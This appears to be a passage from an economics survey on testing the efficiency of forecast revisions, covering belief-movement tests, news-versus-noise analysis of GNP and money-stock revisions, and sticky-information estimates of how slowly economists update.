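Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the working paper for their 2021 article. The chance of two heads starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the second toss takes it to 0 or 100, so the squared changes add up to $1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16$. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0 and stays there, so the total is $1/16$. Each case occurs half the time, so the average total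 is $3/16$, which equals $0.25 \times 0.75$.

The expected sum of squared changes in a probability does not depend on when the evidence arrives or in how many pieces. For a forecaster who starts at 50 per cent, it is 0.25. If she learns everything in one step, she moves by 50 points. If she learns it in 25 equally informative steps, the typical step is about 10 points, and with 100 steps it is 5. People who update often should therefore make smaller updates, and large daily swings are a bad sign.

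Squaring the distances matters because plain distances can add up to more than any limit if the process has enough tiny steps, so a long total distance proves nothing.

A single series can show too much movement. If a forecaster starts at 50 per cent and then swings between 40 and 60, each swing adds 0.04, so six swings add 0.24, just under the expected total of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sound series starting at 50 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of a total above 2.07, or about 52 such swings. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31, or about 33 swings.

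Too little movement is much harder to establish than too much. In the ten-day example, the expected total is 0.086, but nine series in ten fall steadily to zero, with a total of only 0.0009. Nearly all the expected movement comes from the few series in which the event happens.

Foster and Stine tried the rule on professional basketball, using the score every 15 seconds in 4,622 games. Each series starts at 50 per cent, before anyone knows which team is at home, so the total should average 0.25. Their crude model uses only the home team and the current score difference. In the 1,161 games held out for testing, its total averaged 0.437. The model treats a five-point lead in the first quarter like a five-point lead with ten seconds left, so its probability moves too much after early baskets. A better model, which gives more weight to the score as time runs out, still averaged 0.377.

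They then applied what they call a martingale filter. It splits each forecast into the contributions of successive pieces of news and gives each piece a fixed weight, equal to its average weight across all the forecasts from its arrival onward. The average total movement fell to 0.253, and the mean squared error fell from 0.1598 to 0.1589, so the model's forecasts had been moving more than its information justified. The improvement in accuracy was tiny compared with the reduction in movement. The filter also occasionally produces a "probability" below 0 or above 1.

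### Testing forecasters, algorithms and markets

Many series never reach an outcome, or start from different probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin deal with this by comparing movement with the reduction in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. For a sound forecaster the two are equal on average over any stretch of time. The difference between them for a single revision simplifies to

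$$(2p_t - 1)(p_t - p_{t+1}),$$

which is positive when the forecast moves back towards 50 per cent and negative when it moves further away. The test averages this over many revisions and asks whether the result differs from zero by more than chance. Dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction gives a ratio that should be 1, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20 per cent too much movement.

Forecasters who overreact to news or gradually discount older evidence produce ratios above 1. Those who underreact, or who have a strong tendency to give earlier beliefs too much weight, produce ratios below 1. In simulations with 100 series, one forecaster gave each signal 85 per cent of its proper weight. The test detected this bias 63 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the ordinary test of whether one revision predicts the next. But the formula always gives zero at exactly 50 per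 cent, so the test can't detect mistakes in revisions made from there. It also almost never detected a wrong starting point when the forecaster updated perfectly from it. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the combined movement across all the series is at least 3, because otherwise thousands of tiny changes from a few series in which little happened can make a sound forecaster look biased.

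Their largest set of individual forecasts comes from a geopolitical tournament in which research groups competed to be the most accurate. Mellers and colleagues (2014) ran the group that did best two years in a row. They randomly assigned volunteers to test whether training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together improved accuracy, and they also combined the forecasts statistically. The data cover 3,408 people and 291 events between 2011 and 2014.

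These forecasters moved their probabilities 20 per cent too much. About 64 per cent of them showed excess movement, and among people who made more forecasts than average it persisted, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year. Random misreporting seems an unlikely explanation, since the errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50 per cent. However, the forecasters were paid for taking part regardless of accuracy, which may have made some of them careless. They also averaged only 119 forecasts on 55 events, or about two per event, so the result applies more to people who revise occasionally than to those who adjust their numbers every day.

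A ratio of 1.2 doesn't show which mistake a forecaster made. In a simulation with a steady flow of equally strong signals, overweighting each signal by 15 per cent gave a ratio of 1.16. Forgetting gave almost the same ratio, 1.14, when the forecaster underweighted her previous belief by just 5 per cent each time.

The baseball website Fangraphs, by contrast, publishes estimates of each team's chance of winning that move too little after each play. Their ratio was 0.93 over 11,753 games. Fangraphs bases the estimates on how often teams in the same situation won over roughly the previous ten years. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that if leads have become safer since then, the estimates will understate the leading team's chances. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came closest to the rule. Their ratio was 1.05 across some 286,000 sporting events, and 1.01 without the very smallest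 trades. Trading may cancel out some of the excess movement in individual traders' beliefs.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This could explain why forecasts move too much even though forecasters are often criticized as slow. Someone following a question through months of minor news could revise too much overall and still revise too little on the day something important happens.

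An expected wage or inflation rate, unlike a probability, has no fixed scale, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild, could be almost certain under some set of possible outcomes. If the forecaster also states her uncertainty, the rule applies again, and expected squared movement must equal the expected fall in variance. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied this test to wage expectations in a nationally representative survey and found that movement was 518 per cent of uncertainty reduction. Their simulations suggest that measurement error can't account for all of that. They also found that people revised more after wage offers above their expectations.

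### Testing the whole distribution

A forecaster can get every mean right and still misstate her uncertainty throughout. Wilkinson and Ferro give an example in which the outcome is the sum of several independent shocks, each with a variance of 1, but the forecaster believes each variance is 4. Her mean is always the best possible one, the sum of the shocks so far. Its revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, so Nordhaus's tests don't detect the error. Her probability that the outcome will exceed a threshold might reveal it, but each threshold checks the distribution at only one point.

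Wilkinson and Ferro (June 2026) check the entire distribution. They draw a random number from the later of two successive forecasts of the same outcome and find its percentile in the earlier one. If today's forecast is sound, tomorrow's forecast, averaged over everything that might happen by then, equals today's. The percentiles should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 100 and be independent of one another. For the last forecast, they use the actual outcome instead of a random draw. Researchers have long used percentiles in this way for rolling-event forecasts. The new step is to treat a draw from the next forecast as an outcome, which gives a valid test of fixed-event distributions without further assumptions about how the revisions behave.

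In the example with the misjudged shocks, the percentiles bunch in the middle. With four shocks to come, the forecaster's distribution has a variance of 16, while draws from her next forecast have a variance of 13 around the same mean. About 55 per cent of these draws land in the middle half of her distribution, rather than 50 per cent. By the last forecast the figure is 82 per cent. The test also detects a forecaster who always publishes the midpoint between her previous mean and the mean she now believes. Her percentiles are too high when she is still catching up with upward news, and too low when the news was downward.

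The test can miss some faults. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts in which the first looks consistent with the second, and the second with the third, but comparing the first with the third reveals a fault. Like other tests of internal consistency, it would probably also pass forecasts of an unrelated event, since only the final percentile involves the real outcome. Their examples are all theoretical, so it is not yet clear how many real series the test needs to detect errors of an ordinary size.

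## When an official figure is revised, was the first version incomplete or wrong?

The forecast series in the previous sections end when the outcome becomes known. Many economic outcomes are never quite settled, because statistical agencies keep revising their figures for past periods. In 2011 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, raised its estimate of the fall in output during the 2007–2009 recession from 4.1 to 5.1 per cent. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (Kuang, 2026) gives this example and another in which a revision turned an apparent expansion in the first quarter of 2014 into a contraction.

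An agency's first estimate may be off because some of the data hadn't come in and the agency had to guess the rest, or because it measured something badly, for instance by using too small a sample or making a clerical error. Economists call a revision news if it replaces a good guess with later data, and noise if it removes a measurement error. Someone who reads today that output grew by 4 per cent can expect the final figure to be 4 per cent if revisions are news, but closer to the average if they are noise.

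### Two models with opposite predictions

Call the first published figure $P$, the final figure $Y$ and the revision $r = Y - P$. In the news model, the final figure is the first one plus information $\nu$ that nobody could have predicted when the agency published $P$:

$$Y = P + \nu, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\nu, P) = 0.$$

The revision is then $\nu$ itself, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,P) = 0, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(r,Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\nu), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(P) + \operatorname{Var}(\nu).$$

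This is the standard for an efficient forecast, applied to a quarter that is already over. In the noise model, the first figure is the final one plus an error $\eta$ that has nothing to do with how fast the economy grew:

$$P = Y + \eta, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\eta, Y) = 0.$$

The revision takes the error out again, so $r = -\eta$ and

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,Y) = 0, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(r,P) = -\operatorname{Var}(\eta), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(P) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta).$$

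Suppose growth averages 2 per cent. In the news half of the table below, the early data indicate growth of 1 or 3 per cent, and later data raise or lower that estimate by one percentage point. In the noise half, true growth is 1 or 3 per cent, and a sampling error raises or lowers the first figure by one percentage point. All four rows are equally likely.

| News: first | News: final | News: revision | Noise: first | Noise: final | Noise: revision |
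| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Every revision is one point in both models, but the direction follows a different pattern in each. In the news model, a first figure of 3 becomes 2 as often as it becomes 4. In the noise model, a first figure of 4 always comes down and a first figure of 0 always goes up. The final figures have twice the variance of the first ones in the news model and half the variance in the noise model.

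Researchers test the models with two regressions, one on each figure:

$$r = \alpha + \beta P + u, \qquad r = \gamma + \delta Y + v.$$

If the revision is news, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be zero and $\delta$ is positive (0.5 in the example). If it is noise, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ must be zero and $\beta$ is negative (−0.5 in the example).

The slope $\beta$ also tells a reader what to do with a first figure. If it is zero, the first figure is the best estimate of the final one and the reader should leave it alone. If the figure contains noise, the reader should shrink it towards the long-run mean $\mu$:

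$$\text{best estimate} = \mu + k(P - \mu), \qquad k = 1 + \beta = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta)}.$$

In the noise half of the table, $k$ is 0.5, so a first figure of 4 per cent should be read as 3. Economists call this adjustment signal extraction. An economist who raises next year's forecast only a little after a strong but noisy first figure is using the figure correctly, though she may look slow to react.

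### American output

In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) applied these tests to gross national product (GNP), which is similar to GDP and was then the most watched measure of the American economy. They compared five successive estimates of annualized growth for each of the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each estimate for real (inflation-adjusted) growth, and the standard deviation for nominal (unadjusted) growth.

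| Estimate | Real growth: mean | Real growth: standard deviation | Nominal growth: standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 days before the quarter ends | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 15 days after | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 45 days after | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 75 days after | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| "Final" (as of February 1985) | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

BEA had to guess a good deal of the 15-day estimate. It had no figure for corporate profits, and it had only two of the quarter's three months of data for most of investment, government spending and trade. As a result, the revisions to real growth between the 15-day and final estimates were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the 15-day estimate showed no growth, a reader could be only 80 per cent confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8 and +2.8 per cent. *The Nature of GNP Revisions* reports an average size of 1.6 points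 for the same revision from 1974 to 1984, when growth averaged 2.9 per cent.

The final figures had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which strongly suggests that the revisions were news. If the 15-day estimate were a pure forecast, the standard deviation of the final figures should be $\sqrt{4.0^2 + 2.2^2}$, or 4.6. If the estimate were the final figure plus pure noise, that standard deviation should be $\sqrt{4.0^2 - 2.2^2}$, or 3.3.

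Mankiw and Shapiro also regressed the revision of real growth on the 15-day estimate and found a slope of −0.01. If revisions of that size had been pure noise, the slope would have been about −0.30. The standard error is roughly 0.1, so the result rules out pure noise but not a modest amount of noise mixed in with the news. For nominal growth the slope was 0.10, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The revision from the 75-day to the final estimate, however, was clearly correlated with the final figure, at 0.55 for nominal growth and 0.44 for real growth.

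To test for strong efficiency, Mankiw and Shapiro checked whether the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the change in the Standard and Poor's share index or the season of the year helped to predict the revisions. None did, but they warned against making too much of this because the sample was small. They found one predictable step, between the 45-day and 75-day estimates, when estimated real growth rose by 0.3 points on average. But this revision was usually tiny, and the total revision to the final figure showed no such pattern, so they thought the result might be a statistical accident.

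They also tested whether BEA corrected its errors gradually, as Nordhaus had found that forecasters tend to do. They regressed the revision after the 45-day estimate on the revision just before it, found a slope not significantly different from zero, and concluded that BEA did not correct gradually. This is their weakest result. For real growth the estimated slope was 0.82, so an early upward revision of one point tended to precede another of about 0.8 points. The standard error was about 0.5, so the data are consistent with either prompt or rather slow correction.

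### The money stock

Two years earlier, Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro (1984) had set out the test formally in *Are Preliminary Announcements of the Money Stock Rational Forecasts?* Using quarterly data without seasonal adjustment, they studied the Federal Reserve's first announcements of the money stock (mainly cash and bank deposits) and reached the opposite answer. According to *Short-Term Interest Rates, Weekly Money Announcements and Rational Forecasts* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1986), they found that the first announcement wasn't a rational forecast of the final figure, and that anyone could improve it using asset prices. That counts against the news model, because the agency could have used those prices too. Mankiw and Shapiro describe the early money figures as closer to the true series plus measurement error.

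They suggest that the difference comes from how the two agencies work. BEA staff meet before each release to evaluate and adjust the estimates, so the published number already includes a judgement about the missing data. The Federal Reserve both measures the money stock and tries to control it, so it may be reluctant to add judgement to the measurement. None of these papers tests that explanation directly.

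Weekly figures did no better than quarterly ones. *Short-Term Interest Rates, Weekly Money Announcements and Rational Forecasts* concludes that the announced weekly changes in the money stock weren't rational forecasts of the actual changes. Market participants who were surveyed didn't predict the announcements efficiently either.

But Kavajecz and Collins (1995), in *Rationality of Preliminary Money Stock Estimates*, blamed much of the problem on seasonal adjustment. Statisticians adjust a series to remove its usual pattern over the year, such as the extra cash people hold before Christmas, and they revise their estimate of the pattern as more years of data come in. Kavajecz and Collins tested four definitions of the money stock and found that the first growth rates were rational forecasts of the final ones in the unadjusted data but not in the adjusted data. Using simulations, they traced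 the problem to the Federal Reserve's particular adjustment procedure. The rational result for unadjusted data is hard to reconcile with the 1984 result, which also came from unadjusted data. The standard example of noise may therefore depend partly on the period or the definition of money that the researchers chose.

### Figures that contain both

News and noise are the two extremes, and an agency can easily produce a mixture. Suppose that $X$ is the best forecast the agency could have made, that it publishes $X$ plus an error $\eta$, and that news $\nu$ arrives later:

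$$P = X + \eta, \qquad Y = X + \nu, \qquad r = \nu - \eta.$$

If the noise $\eta$ in the first figure and the news $\nu$ in the final one are uncorrelated with $X$ and with each other, the revision has a covariance of $-\operatorname{Var}(\eta)$ with the first figure and $\operatorname{Var}(\nu)$ with the final one. When both noise and news are present, the revision is therefore correlated with both figures, and neither the pure noise model nor the pure news model fits. Comparing the variances of the two figures can mislead, because they are equal whenever the noise and the news have equal variance, however large the revisions are.

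Canadian money figures look like such a mixture. In *How Informative are Preliminary Announcements of the Money Stock in Canada?*, Milbourne and Smith used monthly data with several revisions of each figure. They rejected pure noise as an explanation because the revisions were correlated with the final values, and they found the first figures roughly unbiased as forecasts. But the revisions followed a seasonal pattern, and changes in how fast short-term interest rates were moving helped predict revisions to the narrowest measure of money. The first figures had therefore left out some available information.

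A user facing a mixture can estimate the slope $\beta$ from past revisions and shrink the first figure by the amount it implies, without deciding which model is right. Kuang builds this into a method for predicting the later release of four American inflation series. He regresses past revisions on first releases, with a separate constant for each calendar month, and combines the result with an existing forecast of the first release. Agencies have published revisions for far longer than most institutions have kept their forecasts, so this method can use more data. For the price index of personal consumption expenditures (PCE), Kuang typically had 258 past revisions for the regression, but only 49 cases with a forecast, a first release and a later release.

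Kuang scored each method's prediction intervals on their width and on how far outside them the outcomes fell. His method scored 27 to 28 per cent better than a more elaborate model that treats successive releases jointly. When he gave recent data more weight, his intervals contained 124 of 134 outcomes, the same number as the elaborate model's, and were about a third narrower. Kuang doesn't test whether the revisions are news or noise, and a better interval could come from the monthly constants as much as from the slope. His results show that the history of revisions is useful for prediction, whatever mixture of news and noise produced it.

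### What the test can miss

The "final" figure is only the latest one. BEA revised the previous three years of accounts each July and overhauled the whole set about every five years. In the GNP study, the "final" figure for late 1982 was the one available in February 1985, barely two years later. Mankiw and Shapiro got similar results when they extended the sample to the middle of 1985, but they preferred the shorter sample because agencies might still revise recent "final" figures substantially.

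The test cannot detect an error that remains in every revision. If BEA omits the same cash business from its first and final estimates, the omission cancels out of $Y - P$. A revision can even make a figure worse and still look like news. Suppose the first figures in the news half of the table, 1 and 3, were exactly right, and a faulty later survey added or subtracted a point at random. The table would be the same, and the regressions would classify the survey's mistakes as new information. Interpreting the test therefore also requires knowing how the agency collects its data. For GNP, that knowledge supports the test's result fairly well, because the later estimates drew on tax returns and full censuses that the early ones lacked.

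Revisions to different quarters may also move together without being predictable. If a census shows that BEA had underestimated a whole year, the estimates for all four quarters rise, but nobody could have predicted this before the census came out. The rule that efficient revisions are uncorrelated applies to successive revisions of the same quarter. Economists had found correlation across quarters in GNP revisions long before 1986, and Mankiw and Shapiro explain that this correlation alone is not evidence of inefficiency.

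A finding about a total doesn't necessarily hold for its components. Philip Howrey forecast revisions to inventory investment, one component of GNP, even though Mankiw and Shapiro couldn't forecast revisions to GNP. They think the errors in the components probably cancel out in the total, though their test may also have been too weak to find a pattern.

A change of definition can revise a figure without adding news about the economy or correcting a mistake. If BEA decided to count unpaid housework in GNP, for example, the figures for every past year would jump. Changes of definition cause the same problem for forecasts of AI milestones. Mankiw and Shapiro avoided it by using series that BEA had recalculated on its 1980 definitions. When they started the sample in 1968 instead, some tests rejected efficiency. The older estimates had been through two overhauls and a change of base year, so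 the adjustments meant to make them comparable may have caused the rejections. BEA's early estimates may also have been worse in those years.

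## Do economists revise their forecasts too slowly?

When economists raise their average forecast of growth or inflation, they usually raise it again next time, and the outcome tends to be higher still. Researchers have reported this pattern since the 1980s, though some series don't show it. A forecast that moves this way is too slow in the sense used in earlier sections, because a reader could have predicted part of the next revision. It is harder to say how slow the forecasts are, and whether anybody could have used the pattern at the time.

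Nearly all the evidence comes from two regressions:

$$r_{i+1} = a + b\,r_i + u, \qquad e_i = c + d\,r_i + v.$$

These are Nordhaus's two tests of weak efficiency written as regressions, so both slopes are zero for an efficient forecaster. In the second, the error-on-revision regression, a positive slope means that the forecaster should have revised further, and a negative slope means that she revised too far or that her forecasts contain random error.

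### What slowness and noise do to the tests

Suppose that a forecaster puts 60 per cent of each piece of news into her forecast at once and the other 40 per cent into the next one. If the pieces of news $\varepsilon$ are independent and each has a variance of 1, her revision is

$$r_t = 0.6\,\varepsilon_t + 0.4\,\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Each revision has a variance of 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. Two successive revisions share one piece of news, so their covariance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and their correlation is 0.24/0.52, or about 0.46. The second regression gives the same slope, because her latest forecast still leaves out 40 per cent of the latest news. After she raises her forecast by one point, it is still 0.46 points too low on average.

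Another forecaster uses all the news at once, but each of her forecasts contains a fresh random error $\eta$ with half the variance of the news. When she revises, she removes the old error and adds a new one:

$$r_t = \varepsilon_t + \eta_t - \eta_{t-1}.$$

The variance is now 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2. Each revision removes the error that the previous one added, so successive revisions have a covariance of −0.5 and a correlation of −0.25. The error-on-revision slope is also −0.25.

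A forecaster can have both faults. If she holds back 40 per cent of the news and also adds random error with 0.24 times the variance of the news, the two effects cancel exactly and she passes both tests. Averaging a panel's forecasts removes much of the random error, so slowness should be easier to see in a consensus forecast than in one person's forecasts.

The two regressions can also give different results. If the slow forecaster adds the missing 40 per cent two forecasts later instead of one, neighbouring revisions no longer contain any of the same news and the first slope is zero. The second slope is still 0.46, because the forecast is incomplete until then.

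### The American forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s

Nordhaus applied the tests to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests. If the tests had been independent and the forecasts efficient, about half of the correlations should have been negative. The tests can't have been fully independent, because an oil shock moves forecasts of oil prices, energy use and the economy together, but a split of 50 to 1 is still hard to attribute to chance.

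Nordhaus and Steven Durlauf had already studied about 1,200 changes made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast. Their paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), concluded that forecasters processed new information slowly. The pattern was consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes, and there were also signs that they moved towards the consensus. But the 1,200 changes amount to far fewer than 1,200 separate tests, because much of the sample concerns the same oil shock, the same fight against inflation and the same pair of recessions.

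Researchers usually deal with short series by pooling revisions for several events, as Clements proposed. With 20 revisions to one event, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.22, so even the slow forecaster above would be barely distinguishable from an efficient one. With 150 revisions, the standard error falls to about 0.08 if the revisions are independent. Clements also considered how to interpret tests that reject efficiency because successive revisions are negatively correlated, whereas Nordhaus usually found positive correlation.

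### British inflation, where the pattern is missing

Bakhshi and colleagues tested the average inflation forecasts of about 70 fund managers in the Merrill Lynch survey. They typically had 23 monthly forecasts of the inflation rate for each of the seven Decembers from 1994 to 2000.

In the pooled data, the slope was −0.06 on the previous month's revision and −0.13 on the one before, and neither differs reliably from zero. The ordinary standard error for the first slope is 0.09, but it treats every revision as independent. Each survey collected forecasts for two years, and a fall in the exchange rate would move both. When Bakhshi and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error rose to 0.13, which is what about half as many independent revisions would give. Even with the larger standard error, the first slope is very unlikely to be above 0.2, so the fund managers' average didn't behave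 like the slow forecaster with a correlation of 0.46.

Regressions of forecast errors on earlier revisions seem to show overreaction. With a separate constant for each event, Bakhshi and colleagues report slopes of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two previous revisions. The errors in their table appear to be forecast minus outcome, because the average error for 1994 is positive and the forecasts for that year were too high. If errors were instead outcome minus forecast, the slopes would be −0.48 and −0.38.

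But efficient forecasts would produce nearly the same slopes. The outcome is the same throughout an event, so giving each event its own constant removes the outcome from the regression, leaving only the relation between each forecast's level and the revisions just before it. An upward revision raises the later forecasts for that event but not the earlier ones, so the forecasts that follow it tend to lie above the event's average. In a martingale of about 20 forecasts with equally large revisions on average, this effect alone produces slopes between −0.4 and −0.5. With one constant for all seven events, the slopes shrink to −0.16 and −0.20, with standard errors above 0.3. I would therefore not count the British data as evidence of overreaction.

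The fund managers had a different problem. They forecast too much inflation for six of the seven years, by 0.46 points on average over all seven. Their revisions averaged −0.04 points a month, or nearly a point over the life of a forecast. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that this needn't be irrational. Britain had left the European exchange-rate mechanism in 1992 and adopted a new approach to inflation, and people may have needed several years of low inflation to believe in it.

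### Growth forecasts before recessions

Forecasts of economic growth provide many more events. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) collects consensus forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. The table shows how many of these recessions the average forecast predicted, how far out it was, and how often it predicted a recession that didn't come.

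| Month of forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | Average error in recession years | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April of the year before | 5 | −5.9 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | −4.8 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | −2.0 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | −0.4 | 33 |

In April of the year before a recession, the typical forecast for the recession year was growth of about 3 per cent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better. It missed 147 of the 153 recessions at that stage, and its errors over all years had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the consensus.

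This record doesn't by itself show that forecasters revised too slowly, even though it looks terrible. If output has a 30 per cent chance of falling by 3 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of growing by 3 per cent, the mean forecast is growth of 1.2 per cent. A forecaster who publishes means will predict a fall in output only when a recession is already likely or may be very deep.

We also cannot learn much from how often forecasters cut their numbers in these years. They lowered the forecast between October and April in 147 of the 153 cases, but An and colleagues chose the years by how they ended, and any forecaster's revisions will look one-sided in a sample chosen that way. In the earlier example with four pieces of inflation news, five of the sixteen possible years end with inflation of 1 per cent or less. Each revision is downward in four of those five years, even though the forecaster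 is perfectly efficient.

The proper test uses all 1,306 cases. An and colleagues regressed the forecast revision between April and October of the target year on the revision over the previous six months. The slope was 0.35 for the consensus forecast and 0.21 for the IMF's, both with standard errors of 0.04. When the consensus forecast fell by one percentage point between October and April, it typically fell by about another third of a point by the following October. The slopes were larger for emerging economies (0.38 for the consensus and 0.27 for the IMF) than for advanced ones (0.29 and 0.09).

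They then let the slope differ in recession years. It fell from 0.35 to 0.09 for the consensus and from 0.13 to 0.02 for the IMF. Neither recession figure is distinguishable from zero, and An and colleagues conclude that forecasters stop being slow in recessions. I don't find this convincing, because the choice of years biases the result. Suppose two countries start with the same forecast and output falls by 3 per cent in both. The one whose forecasters cut more by April has less left to cut by October. Comparing recession years with one another therefore pushes the slope down, and could hide considerable slowness.

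Booms help test whether forecasters are just reluctant to announce bad news. An and colleagues looked at years in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasters were slow to predict these booms too, and in December of the boom year their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Later corrections to the growth figures may explain part of this gap, but a reluctance to predict recessions would not explain why forecasts were too low in booms.

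### From a slope to a delay

A slope of 0.35 says that forecasts are slow without saying how long news takes to reach them. For that we need a model of the delay. In the simplest one, which economists call sticky information, a random share $L$ of forecasters does nothing in a given quarter and repeats its old numbers. The rest move straight to the best available forecast, $E_t$. Because the people who do nothing are a random sample, their average is the same as last quarter's average, $F_{t-1}$. The new average is then

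$$F_t = L\,F_{t-1} + (1-L)\,E_t.$$

Solving for $E_t$ and subtracting $F_t$ gives the distance that the average still has to go:

$$E_t - F_t = \frac{L}{1-L}\,(F_t - F_{t-1}).$$

The outcome equals $E_t$ plus news that nobody has yet, so the error of the average forecast is

$$Y - F_t = \frac{L}{1-L}\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{later news}.$$

This is the error-on-revision regression, with a slope of $L/(1-L)$. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) derived it in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* to measure delay in surveys.

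For example, suppose half of all forecasters update each quarter, and news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2 to 4 per cent. The average forecast rises to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75. The first revision is one point and leaves an error of one point, and the second is half a point and leaves an error of half a point. So the slope is 1, which equals $L/(1-L)$ when $L$ is 0.5.

In the same example, each revision is half the size of the one before, so the slope of one revision on the last is $L$. The two slopes are consistent because an error is the sum of all later revisions. After a revision of one point, we expect further revisions of $L$, $L^2$, $L^3$ and so on, which add up to $L/(1-L)$.

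In *Information Rigidities* (2014), Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues used this to estimate $L$ from revisions alone. They took growth forecasts for 36 countries between 1989 and 2010 and measured revisions over three months. The estimate was about 0.5 for both advanced and emerging economies, which would mean that forecasters update every six months on average. Estimates for individual countries varied a lot, and a few, including India's, were negative.

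This agrees well with the slope of 0.35 that An and colleagues found for six-month revisions. If $L$ is 0.5 per quarter, the slope between successive six-month revisions, each containing two quarterly ones, should be $L(1+L)/2$, or 0.375. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, since both groups used the same survey firm's forecasts and many of the same countries and years. Tamirisa, Loungani and Stekler (2011), in *Information Rigidity in Growth Forecasts*, also reported slow revision in forecasts for 46 countries.

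### Slow averages without idle forecasters

Taken literally, sticky information is a strange description of people whose job is to follow the economy. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the same regression holds if everyone updates all the time and sees the economy imperfectly. Suppose that each forecaster receives her own signal of current inflation, equal to the truth $x_t$ plus a private error. She gives the signal a weight of $G$ and her earlier forecast a weight of $1-G$. When we average over many forecasters, the private errors cancel:

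$$F_t = G\,x_t + (1-G)\,F_{t-1}.$$

The average forecast moves a fraction $G$ of the way to the truth and leaves a fraction $1-G$, so the remaining error is $(1-G)/G$ times the revision. If inflation persists from one quarter to the next, the error and the revision shrink by the same factor in forecasts of later quarters, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio is the earlier formula with $1-G$ in place of $L$.

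In this model, each forecaster is right to be cautious. Her signal is unreliable, and moving all the way to it would add noise to her forecast. The average forecast still adjusts too slowly, because the panel as a whole has far better information than any member. If the forecasters pooled their signals, the errors would cancel and they could all revise fully right away. The regression on averages therefore measures what Coibion and Gorodnichenko call information rigidity, and a positive slope doesn't mean that any forecaster made a mistake.

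The argument holds only if the errors are private. If all forecasters read the same faulty official figure, the error doesn't cancel in the average. In the extreme case, where everyone sees only that figure and uses it well, the panel behaves like one efficient forecaster and the slope is zero. Shared errors therefore push the estimate down. Coibion and Gorodnichenko repeated their estimates with a method meant to allow for this, and their conclusions hardly changed.

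A third possible explanation is that forecasters know the best forecast but are reluctant to change their minds in public. This leads to the same equation, with the slope measuring their reluctance. Separating the three explanations requires the records of individual forecasters as well as the average. Dovern and colleagues found that individual forecasters' revisions are less predictable than revisions to the average.

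### How slow are American inflation forecasts?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko used the average inflation forecasts for the current quarter and the next three in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2010. They measured forecast errors against the inflation figures available a year after the period being forecast, so that later changes in the statistical agency's methods wouldn't count as errors. When they regressed these errors on the forecast revisions, the slope was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This means that when the average forecast rose by half a point, inflation averaged about 0.6 points higher than the new forecast.

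A slope of 1.23 implies that $L$ is about 0.55. The average time between updates is $1/(1-L)$ quarters, which equals one plus the slope, or 2.23 quarters. This gives their estimate of six to seven months. Under the noisy-signal interpretation, forecasters give new information a weight of about 0.45.

These figures are imprecise. The 95 per cent range for the slope is about 0.25 to 2.2, which corresponds to average delays from less than four months to almost ten.

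Coibion and Gorodnichenko also tested other predictions of the slow-updating model. If only the change in the forecast matters, the new and old forecasts should enter the regression with equal and opposite coefficients. This is almost exactly what they found, with coefficients of 1.24 and −1.27. Earlier researchers had shown that past inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment could each predict forecasters' errors. If that is only because forecasters haven't caught up with these variables yet, the variables should add nothing once the regression includes the revision. Three of the four lost their significance. Unemployment didn't, and when it was high, inflation still came in below the forecast. This could be a fluke or a feature of a small sample, but it could also mean that forecasters misjudged how much unemployment lowers inflation.

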